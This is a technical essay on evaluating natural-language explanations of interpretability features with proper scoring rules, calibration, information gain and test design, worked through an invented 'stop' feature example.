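Absolute error, |y − p|, isn't proper. If a feature fires with probability q, the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). When q is below one half, this penalty falls as p falls, so the best strategy is to state 0. The table shows the expected penalties when a feature has a 30% chance of firing.

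| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier | Logarithmic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this is one minus the absolute error.

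The flaw matters for rare features. In the invented test of 1,000 passages, the "stop" feature fires on 10 of the 40 passages that contain the word. A reader who knows only the broad description, "the word 'stop'", should state 0.25 on those 40. But under absolute error, the reader would score better by stating 0 on all 40, and would then score the same as someone who had never seen the description.

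The infinite penalties in the last column are a drawback of the logarithmic rule. If a reader states a probability of 0 and the feature fires, no later success can make up for it, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Language models train on the logarithmic rule, applied to each next token. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) mention as a standard criticism that the rule's penalties have no upper limit.

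### Where proper rules come from

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, and one construction produces essentially all of them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general result in 1956, and people usually name the construction after Leonard Savage, who described it in 1971.

A scoring rule can be built from a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that bends upwards like a hanging chain. If a forecaster states probability p, the straight line that touches the curve at p determines their score. The score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected score is the line's height at q.

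Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies below it except where they touch. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects the highest payout from stating q. For the Brier rule, if penalties count as negative payouts, the curve is p² − p. The line that touches it at 0.3 has a height of −0.49 at 1 and −0.09 at 0. These are the Brier payouts for stating 0.3 when the event happens and when it doesn't.

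If part of the curve is straight, every probability stated along that part receives the same line. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper, because a reader can't raise their expected score by lying but also gains nothing by being precise within that part. Ordinary accuracy, which counts any probability above one half as a "yes", is an example. Its curve is a V, so a reader who states 0.51 always scores the same as one who states 0.99.

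The choice of curve also determines which mistakes matter most. Suppose someone acts on a forecast, for example by inspecting a passage, whenever the probability is above a threshold t. This makes sense if the loss is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Mark Schervish showing that a proper rule adds up these losses over all thresholds, with weights that depend on the rule. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule weights them by 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1.

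The 10,000-passage example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader knows how often the feature fires inside and outside each of the four descriptions. With the broad one, for instance, the reader states 0.2 on the 500 covered passages and 0 on the rest. These are the total penalties and costs:

| Measure (lower is better) | Empty | Broad | Specific | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty | 99.0 | 80.0 | 14.7 | 59.6 |
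| Logarithmic penalty (bits) | 808 | 361 | 142 | 529 |
| Cost at a threshold of 0.1 | 90 | 40 | 9.5 | 54 |
| Cost at a threshold of 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 7.5 | 30 |

Both rules rank the specific description first, whereas balanced accuracy ranked the broad one first. Only the logarithmic rule ranks the broad description second, ahead of the narrow one. The broad description is more useful than the narrow one at any threshold below about 0.13, and the logarithmic rule gives those thresholds much more weight. An auditor willing to read nine irrelevant passages to find one firing has a threshold of 0.1, so the logarithmic rule's ranking suits them better.

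### Why the usual scores are not proper

Balanced accuracy and F1 need yes-or-no predictions, so a tester who starts with probabilities has to choose a cut-off, and one half is the obvious choice. With the broad description, an honest reader states a probability of 0.2 for each of the 500 covered passages. This is below the cut-off, so balanced accuracy is 0.5 and F1 is 0. If the reader states 0.6 instead, balanced accuracy rises to 0.98 and F1 to 0.33. Both measures therefore reward the reader for overstating how often the feature fires.

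Setting the cut-off at the base rate fixes part of the problem for balanced accuracy. In this example, balanced accuracy treats one miss as equal to 99 false alarms, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.01, the base rate. The reader then has no reason to exaggerate, but 0.02 and 0.99 still count as the same prediction.

No fixed cut-off works for F1, because the best answer for one passage depends on all the other passages. If the reader predicts one more firing, on a passage where the chance of firing is q, F1's numerator grows by 2q on average and its denominator by 1. On a large test, this raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. So a reader whose other predictions give an F1 of 0.9 should say "yes" only when q is above 0.45, while one at 0.33 should say "yes" when q is above about 0.17.

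*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) notes that versions of precision, recall and F-score for hierarchical labels are widely used but not proper.

Correlation accepts probabilities but ignores their scale. A reader who honestly states 0.2 on the 500 passages and 0 elsewhere gets the same correlation as one who states 1 and 0. Under the Brier rule, the first reader's penalty is 80 and the second's is 400, compared with 99 for stating the base rate everywhere. Correlation is also undefined for a reader who states the same probability on every passage, even when that is the honest answer.

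### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by always forecasting it. Brier noted that calibration alone doesn't show how useful forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often they come close to 0 or 1.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these qualities by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the passages by the stated probability. Let wₖ be the share of passages in group k, pₖ the probability stated there, fₖ the share of the group on which the feature fires, and b the base rate. Then

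Brier penalty = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures miscalibration, the distance between stated and actual frequencies. (Murphy called it "reliability", although it is larger for less reliable forecasts.) The second is resolution, which is large if the groups have very different firing rates. The third is the uncertainty in the base rate, which depends only on the test set.

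Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 100 passages, and four forecasters each state a probability that it fires on each passage. The first forecaster states 0.2 every time. The other three all separate the passages into a group of 20 with 16 firings and a group of 80 with 4 firings, but they assign different probabilities to the two groups.

| Forecaster | Stated on the 20 and the 80 | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier penalty |
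|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Informed | 0.8 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Overconfident | 1 and 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Timid | 0.5 and 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated and differ only in resolution. A vague description puts its reader in the first forecaster's position. If the reader can't tell which passages are more likely to make the feature fire, the honest forecast for every passage is the base rate, so it earns no improvement over that baseline.

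Hedging is different, because a qualification can be right. "Usually" is an accurate description of a group in which the feature fires 80% of the time, and a reader who takes it to mean 0.8 loses nothing. The timid forecaster has the same knowledge but understates it, and does worse than the overconfident one. (Under the logarithmic rule, the overconfident forecaster would have an infinite penalty.)

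Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between two scores. Replacing the overconfident forecaster's 1 and 0 with the observed frequencies gives the informed forecaster's forecasts. The improvement from 0.080 to 0.070 is the miscalibration, and the gap between 0.070 and the base rate's 0.160 is the resolution. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper rule splits in the same way.

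This kind of correction can remove miscalibration but can't add resolution, as the weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out. Relabelling a group of passages with a better number doesn't separate those where the feature fires from the rest. Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small, whatever their expertise, and therefore recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead. In Brier's trial of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only half the occasions when the stated chance was at least 80%. The forecasts still separated wetter days from drier ones, so the Weather Bureau could have improved them just by adjusting the numbers.

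The third term makes raw scores hard to compare across features. If a feature fires once in a thousand passages, a reader who always states the base rate has a Brier penalty of about 0.001, which looks almost perfect. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases. Subtracting the base-rate forecast's penalty gives a more meaningful number and keeps the rule proper, because the reader's answers don't affect that penalty. Also dividing by it, to get a percentage improvement, generally makes the score improper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score this problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

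### Finer information never hurts a calibrated reader

Suppose a second description lets the reader split the first description's groups of passages into smaller ones. The reader could ignore the extra detail, state the same probabilities, and get the same score. Under a proper rule, stating the true frequency within each smaller group is at least as good, so the expected score can't get worse. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score improves whenever the detail changes any of the reader's probabilities.

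*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves this in general, extending earlier results by Bröcker and others. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) calls it "information monotonicity".

The table applies it to the "stop" feature and adds up the penalties over the 1,000 passages. The totals assume that 6 of the 10 firings come after "don't" and 4 after "won't". They also assume that 20 of the 40 "stop" passages are dialogue, and that 5 of the firings are in those 20 and 5 are in the other 20.

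| What the reader knows | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 9.9 | 80.8 |
| Fires on some cases of "stop" | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Same, and always after "don't" | 3.5 | 17.8 |
| Fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0 | 0 |
| Fires on some cases of "stop", and whether each is dialogue | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Same, but believes that dialogue makes firing more likely | 8.4 | 36.6 |

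Each correct and relevant detail lowers the penalty. Knowing whether a passage is dialogue doesn't change the penalty, because the feature fires in a quarter of cases either way. In the last row, a false claim leads the reader to give a probability of 0.4 in dialogue and 0.1 elsewhere, and the penalty is larger than if the reader didn't know which passages were dialogue. Under these rules, detail improves the score only if it improves the predictions.

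Learning that the feature fires on some cases of "stop" achieves 60% of the possible improvement under the logarithmic rule, but only 24% under the Brier rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a similar difference when experts have to pay for information. Every proper rule encourages them to report their beliefs accurately, but some give them much more reason to learn more first. An explainer trained on these scores would get most of its credit for finding the right word under the logarithmic rule, and for finding the exact condition under the Brier rule.

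Bröcker points out that this result applies only when both forecasts are calibrated and one contains all the useful information in the other. If a reader is uncalibrated, bad probabilities can hurt the score more than the extra information helps it. This may be why the precise human explanations in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study scored badly. In the 10,000-passage example, neither the broad nor the narrow description contains all the useful information in the other, which is why the two rules could rank them differently.

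### From scores to confirmation

The logarithmic rule has a direct connection to the measures of confirmation that philosophers debated. Let H be a description and E the result on one test passage. A reader who accepts H gives the result a probability of P(E|H), and without the description the same reader would have given it P(E). The improvement in logarithmic score is

log₂ P(E|H) − log₂ P(E) = log₂ [P(E|H) / P(E)].

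By Bayes' theorem, P(E|H) / P(E) equals P(H|E) / P(H), so the improvement is the logarithm of the ratio measure. Applying this identity to feature explanations is an inference, not an established result.

The left side doesn't contain P(H), so computing it doesn't require a prior probability for the description. On a passage where the "stop" feature fires, the base rate gives that result a probability of 0.01 and the broad description gives it 0.25, a gain of log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. The exact description gives it a probability of 1 and gains 6.6 bits. On "please stop", where the feature doesn't fire, the broad description lowers the probability of the correct result from 0.99 to 0.75 and loses 0.4 bits, while the exact description raises it to 1 and gains 0.01 bits.

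The average improvement also has a name. For a calibrated reader, the expected gain over the base rate is the mutual information between what the reader learns from the description about a passage, X, and whether the feature fires, Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(y|x) / P(y)].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent and never negative. The broad description provides 0.048 bits per passage. No description could provide more than 0.081 bits, the full uncertainty about a feature that fires 1% of the time. Mutual information is the resolution term in the logarithmic version of Murphy's split, so a miscalibrated reader gains less than the mutual information. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) applies the same principle to time series, where extra data improves the best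 possible forecast only if it adds mutual information.

The match with confirmation is exact only if P(E) is the probability the reader would have given without the description. A base rate counted from the test set may differ from that probability, and the difference grows over a series of passages because a reader without a description would learn from the results. After seeing the feature fire on "don't stop" twice, they would expect it to fire the third time, while the base rate stays at 1%. The total gain over a fixed base rate therefore measures how much the description improves on that base rate, but it isn't the log-ratio for the whole test.

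The gain also inherits the ratio's indifference to padding, such as an untested "especially in dialogue".

### What propriety does not guarantee

Strictly proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities and give no bonus for riskier guesses. A reader who knows only the base rate gets the best expected score by stating it. This guarantee applies only to expected scores, so an overconfident reader can still win on a small test. If a feature has an independent 80% chance of firing on each of three passages, it will fire on all three about half the time, and then someone who stated 1 will beat someone who honestly stated 0.8.

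When a reader predicts activation strength as a single number, instead of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and is scored by squared error, the best prediction is the average activation they expect. The score therefore doesn't test the reader's other beliefs. Suppose a feature's activation on a certain word is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. A reader given that description would predict 5, and so would a reader wrongly told that the activation is always 5. Both would have a squared error of 25 every time. Absolute error has a similar limitation because the best prediction is the median, which is 0 for any rare feature.

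To tell the two descriptions apart, the tester has to ask for a whole probability distribution. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier penalties for every question of the form "is the activation at most z?". The description that is always wrong about the strength gets a penalty of 5, and the correct one gets 2.5.

The most serious limit for feature explanations is that a forecaster can improve a proper score by choosing the questions. If two forecasters are honest and equally knowledgeable, one who picks passages where the feature has a 1% chance of firing will have an average Brier penalty of 0.01, and one who picks passages with a 30% chance will have 0.21. Subtracting a baseline removes the credit for easy questions, but a forecaster can still pick the ones where their knowledge helps most. If the 30 passages with a plain "stop"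 are left out of the test, the explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts the remaining 970 perfectly.

Someone writing a description can influence which cases are scored without seeing the test. A description that mentions only "don't stop" doesn't help the reader predict how the feature responds to "won't stop". That omission lowers the description's score if the tester chose the passages in advance and scores all of them. But if the tester checks only the cases that the description mentions, the omission doesn't affect the score, and the safest strategy is to mention very little.

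## How can a sentence be scored as a forecast?

A scoring rule grades probabilities, and an explanation such as "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" contains none. A reader has to turn it into forecasts first, one for each test passage. The procedure could go like this:

1. The tester fixes the test passages before anyone sees the explanation, and records where the feature fires.
2. The reader sees the explanation and one passage, and states the probability that the feature fires there.
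3. The tester corrects the stated probabilities with a conversion table built from other features.
4. The tester scores the corrected probabilities with the logarithmic rule.
5. The tester subtracts the score of the same reader without the explanation, then repeats the test with another feature's explanation as a check.

The result is the information gain of an explanation z, in bits:

gain(z) = Σᵢ [log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) − log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

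Here xᵢ is a passage, yᵢ records whether the feature fired on it, and P is the reader's corrected probability. Each step has some published precedent, but no published study appears to combine all five for feature explanations, so the procedure as a whole is an untested proposal.

The closest precedent is the surprisal score of Paulo and colleagues. It measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a passage when given the explanation instead of the dummy text "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUC with which this difference separates passages where the feature fires from the rest. AUC depends only on the order of the passages, so it discards the size of each difference in bits. Surprisal also agreed least with their other scores, and its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34, against 0.69 for fuzzing. This is probably because the model has to predict the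 whole passage, most of which has nothing to do with the feature. Asking the model directly for the probability that the feature fires avoids this problem.

Outside interpretability, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that estimate how much information a written answer shares with a reference answer. One such score is the rise in the reference's log-probability when a language model sees the answer. Xu and colleagues tried to cheat these scores, and language-model judges, on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, using tricks such as adding empty filler sentences or rewriting firm claims as hedged ones. The judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to fool than the scores. The paper also shows that if the estimated score is always within ε of the true mutual information, a trick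 can raise it by at most 2ε on average, because rewriting a text without new information can't raise its true mutual information with the reference. Xu and colleagues warn that ε may be large for strange text.

Two related projects show that text can be scored with proper rules, which reward reporting one's true probabilities. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses ChatGPT to compare a written report with a reference text, then applies a proper rule to the result. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) searches among proper rules for the one whose scores are closest to human scores.

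### Getting probabilities from a reader

Position in a test passage should not predict where the feature activates. On Chen's randomly cut passages of web text, always guessing the best fixed position gave a correlation of only 0.015 with the activations. A tester who omits the special token that marks the start of a text would grade explanations against the wrong activations. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's snippets, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the token and 0.08 without it.

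Many language models provide a probability for each possible next token, so when the reader is one of these models, its probability of answering "1" instead of "0" can serve as a forecast. Paulo and colleagues suggest this for detection and fuzzing. If a reader gives only yes-or-no answers, several readers can vote. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine votes from human raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if a description applies to 1% of passages, one "yes" raises the probability that it applies to a given passage to only 6%. Two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. The calculation assumes that raters err independently, which copies of one language model won't do.

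Xu and colleagues warn that probabilities obtained by asking a language model are often poorly calibrated. To correct them, the tester can collect the reader's forecasts for a few hundred other features and compare them with how often those features fired. If they fired on half the passages that the reader rated at 0.9, the tester replaces 0.9 with 0.5. The tester has to use other features because a correction based on the feature under test would add information about how often this particular explanation is right, which may not be in the explanation.

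The tester also needs to set a minimum probability, because the penalty in bits would be infinite if the feature fired on a passage where the forecast was zero. Oikarinen and colleagues kept the starting probabilities in their Bayesian calculation between 0.001 and 0.999 for a similar reason. But for a feature that fires on one passage in 10,000, 0.001 is ten times the base rate, so the minimum has to be much lower.

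### The four descriptions in bits

In the invented 10,000-passage example, a reader who knows only the base rate faces 808 bits of uncertainty. Suppose first that the reader also knows how often the feature fires inside and outside each description. The gains, worked out for this example and not measured in any study, are:

| Source of the gain (bits) | Empty | Broad | Specific | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
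| Firings that the description covers | 0 | +432 | +591 | +266 |
| False alarms | 0 | −123 | −21 | 0 |
| Missed firings | 0 | 0 | −33 | −44 |
| Silent passages outside the description | 0 | +138 | +129 | +57 |
| Total | 0 | 447 | 666 | 279 |

The specific description removes 82% of the uncertainty, the broad one 55% and the narrow one 35%. The specific description loses 4.2 bits on each false alarm, while the broad one loses 0.3 because its reader gave a probability of only 0.2. But the broad description has 400 false alarms, and its hits score lower.

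A real reader wouldn't know these rates and couldn't tell from the wording of a broad description that it is right one time in five. Suppose the conversion table gives 0.5 for any passage that fits a description and 0.002 for any other. The gains fall to 595 bits for the specific description, 281 for the broad one and 201 for the narrow one. A reader who applied "some text" literally would state 0.5 for every passage and lose about 9,200 bits.

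The broad description loses 166 bits this way because it overstates how often the feature fires. Adding "but only about one time in five" would recover them if the reader used the phrase correctly. So a hedge can improve the score if it states an accurate rate, but "in various contexts" does not.

### What to subtract

The reader without the explanation must see the same passage as the reader with it. *REV* (2022) scores the reasons that models give for their answers by measuring the new information in them, which is meant to penalise vacuous reasons. *RORA* (2024) objects that the baseline in *REV* uses a vacuous statement where a human judge would have the question. With that baseline, a reason that merely restates the question gets a very high score. A bare base rate has a similar weakness as a baseline for features, because the explanation would get the credit if the marks or the way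 a passage was cut helped the reader guess.

Using a shuffled explanation as the baseline needs more care, because a wrong explanation can do worse than none. If it covers 95 passages, none of which makes the feature fire, and the reader again gives a probability of 0.5 for the covered passages and 0.002 for the rest, the gain is −212 bits. Subtracting that from the specific description's 595 would give 807 bits, almost all of the original uncertainty, even though the description misses ten firings. It is safer to subtract whichever baseline scores higher. A positive gain from shuffled explanations is a warning that the reader is benefiting from something other than what the explanation says about this feature.

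### When half the passages fire

Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages. If a tester does the same in the example and the reader adjusts to the new mixture, the baseline is 0.5 and there are 200 bits of uncertainty. These are the expected gains:

| Test set | Empty | Broad | Specific | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 passages (808 bits) | 0 | 447 | 666 | 279 |
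| 100 firing and 100 random others (200 bits) | 0 | 175 | 151 | 47 |

The broad description now scores higher because it wrongly covers only about four of the 100 silent passages, while the specific description still misses ten firings. The problem is the sample, which hardly resembles ordinary text. The scoring rule is strictly proper and the reader is honest and calibrated, but a proper rule rewards good forecasts of whatever passages the tester chooses, and the broad description is more informative about these 200.

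The tester could instead ask for probabilities that hold in ordinary text and score those on the 200 passages. The specific description then wins by 559 bits to 432, but the score is no longer proper. A reader of the broad description could raise its score from 432 to 641 by stating 0.96 instead of 0.2, while exaggeration could raise the specific description's score to 617 at most.

The tester can correct for the sampling by weighting each passage's score. If a passage makes up a share p of ordinary text and the tester samples it at rate q, its weight is p/q. In the example, each firing passage counts once and each silent passage 99 times. As with correlation, this removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Each false alarm in the sample changes the broad description's estimated gain by 32 bits, so the estimate typically varies by about 62 bits either way. The specific description has only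 five false alarms among 9,900 silent passages, so about 95% of samples contain none and put its gain at 687 bits. Nearly all other samples contain one, which cuts the estimate to 267 bits and usually puts the specific description behind the other two descriptions.

Real scores also vary a lot between samples. When van der Ben and colleagues drew different random sets of passages on which a feature fires, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on another.

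The simplest remedy is to use more passages. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 10,000 passages would cost about 59 cents per explanation, but about $77,000 for all 131,000 features of an autoencoder.

Choosing the passages better takes less computation. The error is smallest when the tester samples each passage in proportion to p times the size of its contribution to the score. The contributions are unknown in advance, but the activations show which passages the feature fires on, and a small model can predict which ones the description covers. Suppose the small model flags 500 silent passages, including all 400 false alarms of the broad description. Scoring 100 of the flagged passages would reduce the typical error from 62 bits to about 6. The tester still has to sample some unflagged passages, because the small model may have missed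 some that the description covers, and the weights can correct only for passages that could have been selected.

This makes the sample depend on the explanation. The rule about fixing the test first still holds, because it only requires fixing the full collection of passages and the sampling method. With correct weights, the explanation affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average.

The saving in practice is uncertain. The preprint by Oikarinen and colleagues reported needing about 30 times fewer inputs, but the conference version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues), reports about 13 times fewer. Combining the raters' votes by Bayes' rule saves another factor of three, for a total of about 40. These figures come from image models and human raters, so the saving for logarithmic scores on text could be quite different.

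### Gain as winnings from a bet

The gain also measures how fast someone could make money with an explanation. Suppose the reader without the explanation sets the odds on each passage, using probabilities of p for "fires" and 1 − p for "silent". A bettor starts with one dollar and bets all their money on every passage, putting a share q on "fires" and 1 − q on "silent", where q is the probability stated with the explanation. The bettor's money is multiplied by q/p if the feature fires and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. After the last passage, the bettor has 2^gain dollars.

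If the odds were right all along, the explanation can't make money on average, because the expected factor is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. A bettor using a worthless explanation has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So a tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can stop as soon as the bettor has $20, a gain of 4.3 bits. Checking after every passage and stopping when the result looks good raises the risk of error with ordinary p-values, but not with this bet.

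The number of passages needed depends on the description. These are the figures for random passages in the example, with a reader who knows the rates:

| | Broad | Specific | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per 100 passages, in bits | 4.5 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Passages to reach 4.3 bits at that rate | 97 | 65 | 155 |
| Average wait for the first hit, in passages | 100 | 111 | 250 |

The middle row is too optimistic, because the bettor makes most of the money in jumps, when the feature fires on a passage the description covers. A single hit multiplies the bettor's money by 20 with the broad description and by 95 with the specific one. In practice, either description would need somewhat more than 100 passages.

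So $20 is easy to reach, and reaching it shows only that an explanation is better than none. To compare two explanations, the tester can use the broad one to set the odds and the specific one to bet. The average gain is then 2.2 bits per 100 passages, so reaching $20 takes at least 200 passages on average.

The guarantee also depends on the odds being accurate. If the feature fires on 2% of the test passages but the baseline probability is 1%, an explanation that leads the reader to forecast 2% for every passage will reach $20 after about 770 passages, even though it doesn't distinguish between passages.

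### What the reader adds

Mutual information takes no account of who is reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but doesn't help anyone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a set V of possible predictors:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

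The first H is the lowest average logarithmic penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and the second is the lowest with X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the corresponding value for a single case can be negative if a predictor would have done better to ignore the input. Likewise, an explanation can have a negative gain on one passage and a positive gain overall.

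A capable reader also fills gaps in an explanation. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", it may guess that "won't" works too, and the explanation gets credit for something it doesn't contain, though a wrong guess lowers its score. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove this credit, because the baseline covers only what the reader knew without the explanation. The credit is partly deserved, since human readers fill gaps too and an explanation that prompts the right guess is useful to them. But the gain then depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so the tester should name the reader, pick one that resembles the people who will use the explanation, and try a weaker one as well.

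Memorization is a more serious problem, because a reader that saw a feature's activations in training may need only a hint to recall them. OpenAI's neurons have been public since 2023, so Chen could not rule this out for the commercial reader. Chen therefore also tested that reader on activations that had never been computed before.

Ambiguous wording, such as "'stop' in a negative sentence", can make two readers disagree. On "they won't stop smiling", where the feature fires, one might state a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average penalty is 1.74 bits, but the average of their forecasts, 0.5, has a penalty of only 1 bit. The difference of 0.74 bits measures their disagreement, and it is zero when all readers state the same probability. Some of the disagreement may be noise, so the tester should ask each reader twice and subtract the disagreement between each reader's own two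 answers.

Another check is to reword the explanation and score it again. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the wording, stable differences between features accounted for 82% and 93% of the variation in detection scores on the two models, but 24% and 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores. A reader in a fuzzing test seems to react to the wording as much as to the meaning.

### Charging for length

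An explainer can also raise the gain by listing cases. A list of memorised passages fails when tested on new ones, but a list of forty trigger words may predict new text very well and still be useless to a person. In one comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, single-concept explanations had an average correlation of 0.18 with the neurons of an image model, while combinations of about four concepts reached 0.29. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore the length of an explanation and say they want to include it in future.

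In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) measure an explanation's length as the number of bits needed to send it. In a two-part code, the sender transmits an explanation and then any information the explanation doesn't determine, and the best explanation gives the shortest total message. When the researchers apply this to autoencoders for GPT-2, a typical one with 65 of its 25,000 features active takes about 1,405 bits per token. The raw activations take 5,376, and an autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible text would take 13,993.

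The same idea would work for sentences, though this is an inference from their work. The net score would be the gain minus the length of the explanation in bits. Listing the 100 firing passages by number removes all 808 bits of uncertainty, but even the most compact list takes about 803 bits, so the net score is only about 5 bits. With a specific description, catching one of the ten missed firings adds about 9.9 bits to the gain, so an extra phrase that takes 15 bits has to catch at least two of them to raise the net score. An untested "especially in dialogue" would now lower the score, because it adds length but no gain.

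One problem with such a length penalty is that a description's length is fixed, while its gain grows with the number of passages. On 10,000 passages the specific description leads the broad one by 219 bits, so 20 extra bits of length hardly matter. On 100 passages the lead is about 2 bits, and the same penalty would reverse the ranking. The tester therefore has to choose a reference amount of text, such as the amount an auditor expects to search, and scale the gain to it.

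The other problem is that the natural way to count bits favours vague wording. If the length is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives the sentence, rare, exact words add more bits than stock phrases such as "in various contexts". In Bayesian terms, subtracting this length gives each explanation a prior of 2^(−length), and the net score is the logarithm of its posterior. This prior brings back some of the preference for safe claims that the gain had removed. Counting words is cruder but doesn't have this bias.

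Word count is a poor guide to an explanation's quality. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the group of features with the lowest interpretability scores had the longest explanations, but they averaged 23.9 words, only slightly more than the 22.1 for the group with the highest scores.

### Features that are broad or respond to several things

The gain rewards a specific explanation only when the feature is specific, and some features are broad. If the feature in the example fired on all 500 passages that the broad description covers, that description would remove all 2,864 bits of uncertainty. A description of only 95 of those passages would remove 424 bits.

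It treats features with several unrelated triggers in the same way. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations suggested "the concept of a buffer". Given examples from the feature's whole range, the explainer produced a description that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". This longer description scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. Suppose such a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, 60 about buffers and 40 about Buffy. An exact description of the first group gains 432 bits, and adding "or Buffy" gains another 376, far more than the two words take to encode.

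But examples from the whole range of activations don't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, they led the explainer to write about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54 on detection, while one based on the strongest activations scored 0.89. The disjunctive description would get a high gain in the buffer case, as would the simpler one in the food case.

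The judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* instead accepts a list of terms only if they describe a single property, and it rejects features that mix unrelated meanings. This is sensible for collecting features that each represent one concept, but not for finding out when a given feature fires, because it would mark down a correct explanation such as "buffers or Buffy". The tester can serve both purposes by scoring the explanation in bits and separately recording how many unrelated triggers it lists.

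## Which tests put a specific claim at risk?

An explanation earns credit for a detail only if the test includes at least one passage whose result would change if the detail were wrong. Without such a passage, a broad description and a specific one lead to the same predictions, so every scoring rule gives them the same score.

### Severe tests

Popper wanted bold hypotheses to face severe tests. He considered a test severe if its result is probable given the hypothesis but improbable given background knowledge alone. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo asks how likely the test was to produce a result less favorable to the claim if the claim were false. Passing a test is poor evidence for a claim if it would probably have passed even if it were false.

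Suppose an explainer writes "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", but the feature fires on every "stop", most strongly after those two words. In the invented collection of 1,000 passages, 30 contain a plain "stop", meaning one that follows neither word. In a top-and-random test with five passages of each kind, the description fits the top five perfectly, so the error shows up only if a random passage contains a plain "stop". The chance of that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, so the false description gets a perfect score 86% of the time. If the tester instead deliberately picks five passages with a plain "stop", the description wrongly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of them.

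Popper's standard needs care here. A feature that fires on 1% of passages will probably be silent on "please stop" whatever its description says, so against the base rate this looks like a feeble test. It is severe only against the rival claim that the feature fires on every "stop". The tester therefore has to list the rivals before choosing the passages:

| Part of the description | Rival claim | Passage that separates them |
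|---|---|---|
| Fires after "won't" | Fires only after "don't" | "it won't stop" |
| Silent on a plain "stop" | Fires on every "stop" | "please stop" |
| Silent on other verbs | Fires on any verb after "don't" | "don't quit" |
| Silent after other negatives | Fires on "stop" after any negative | "can't stop" |

A good result on "please stop" is no evidence about "can't stop", so each row needs its own passages.

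### Hard negatives and counterexamples

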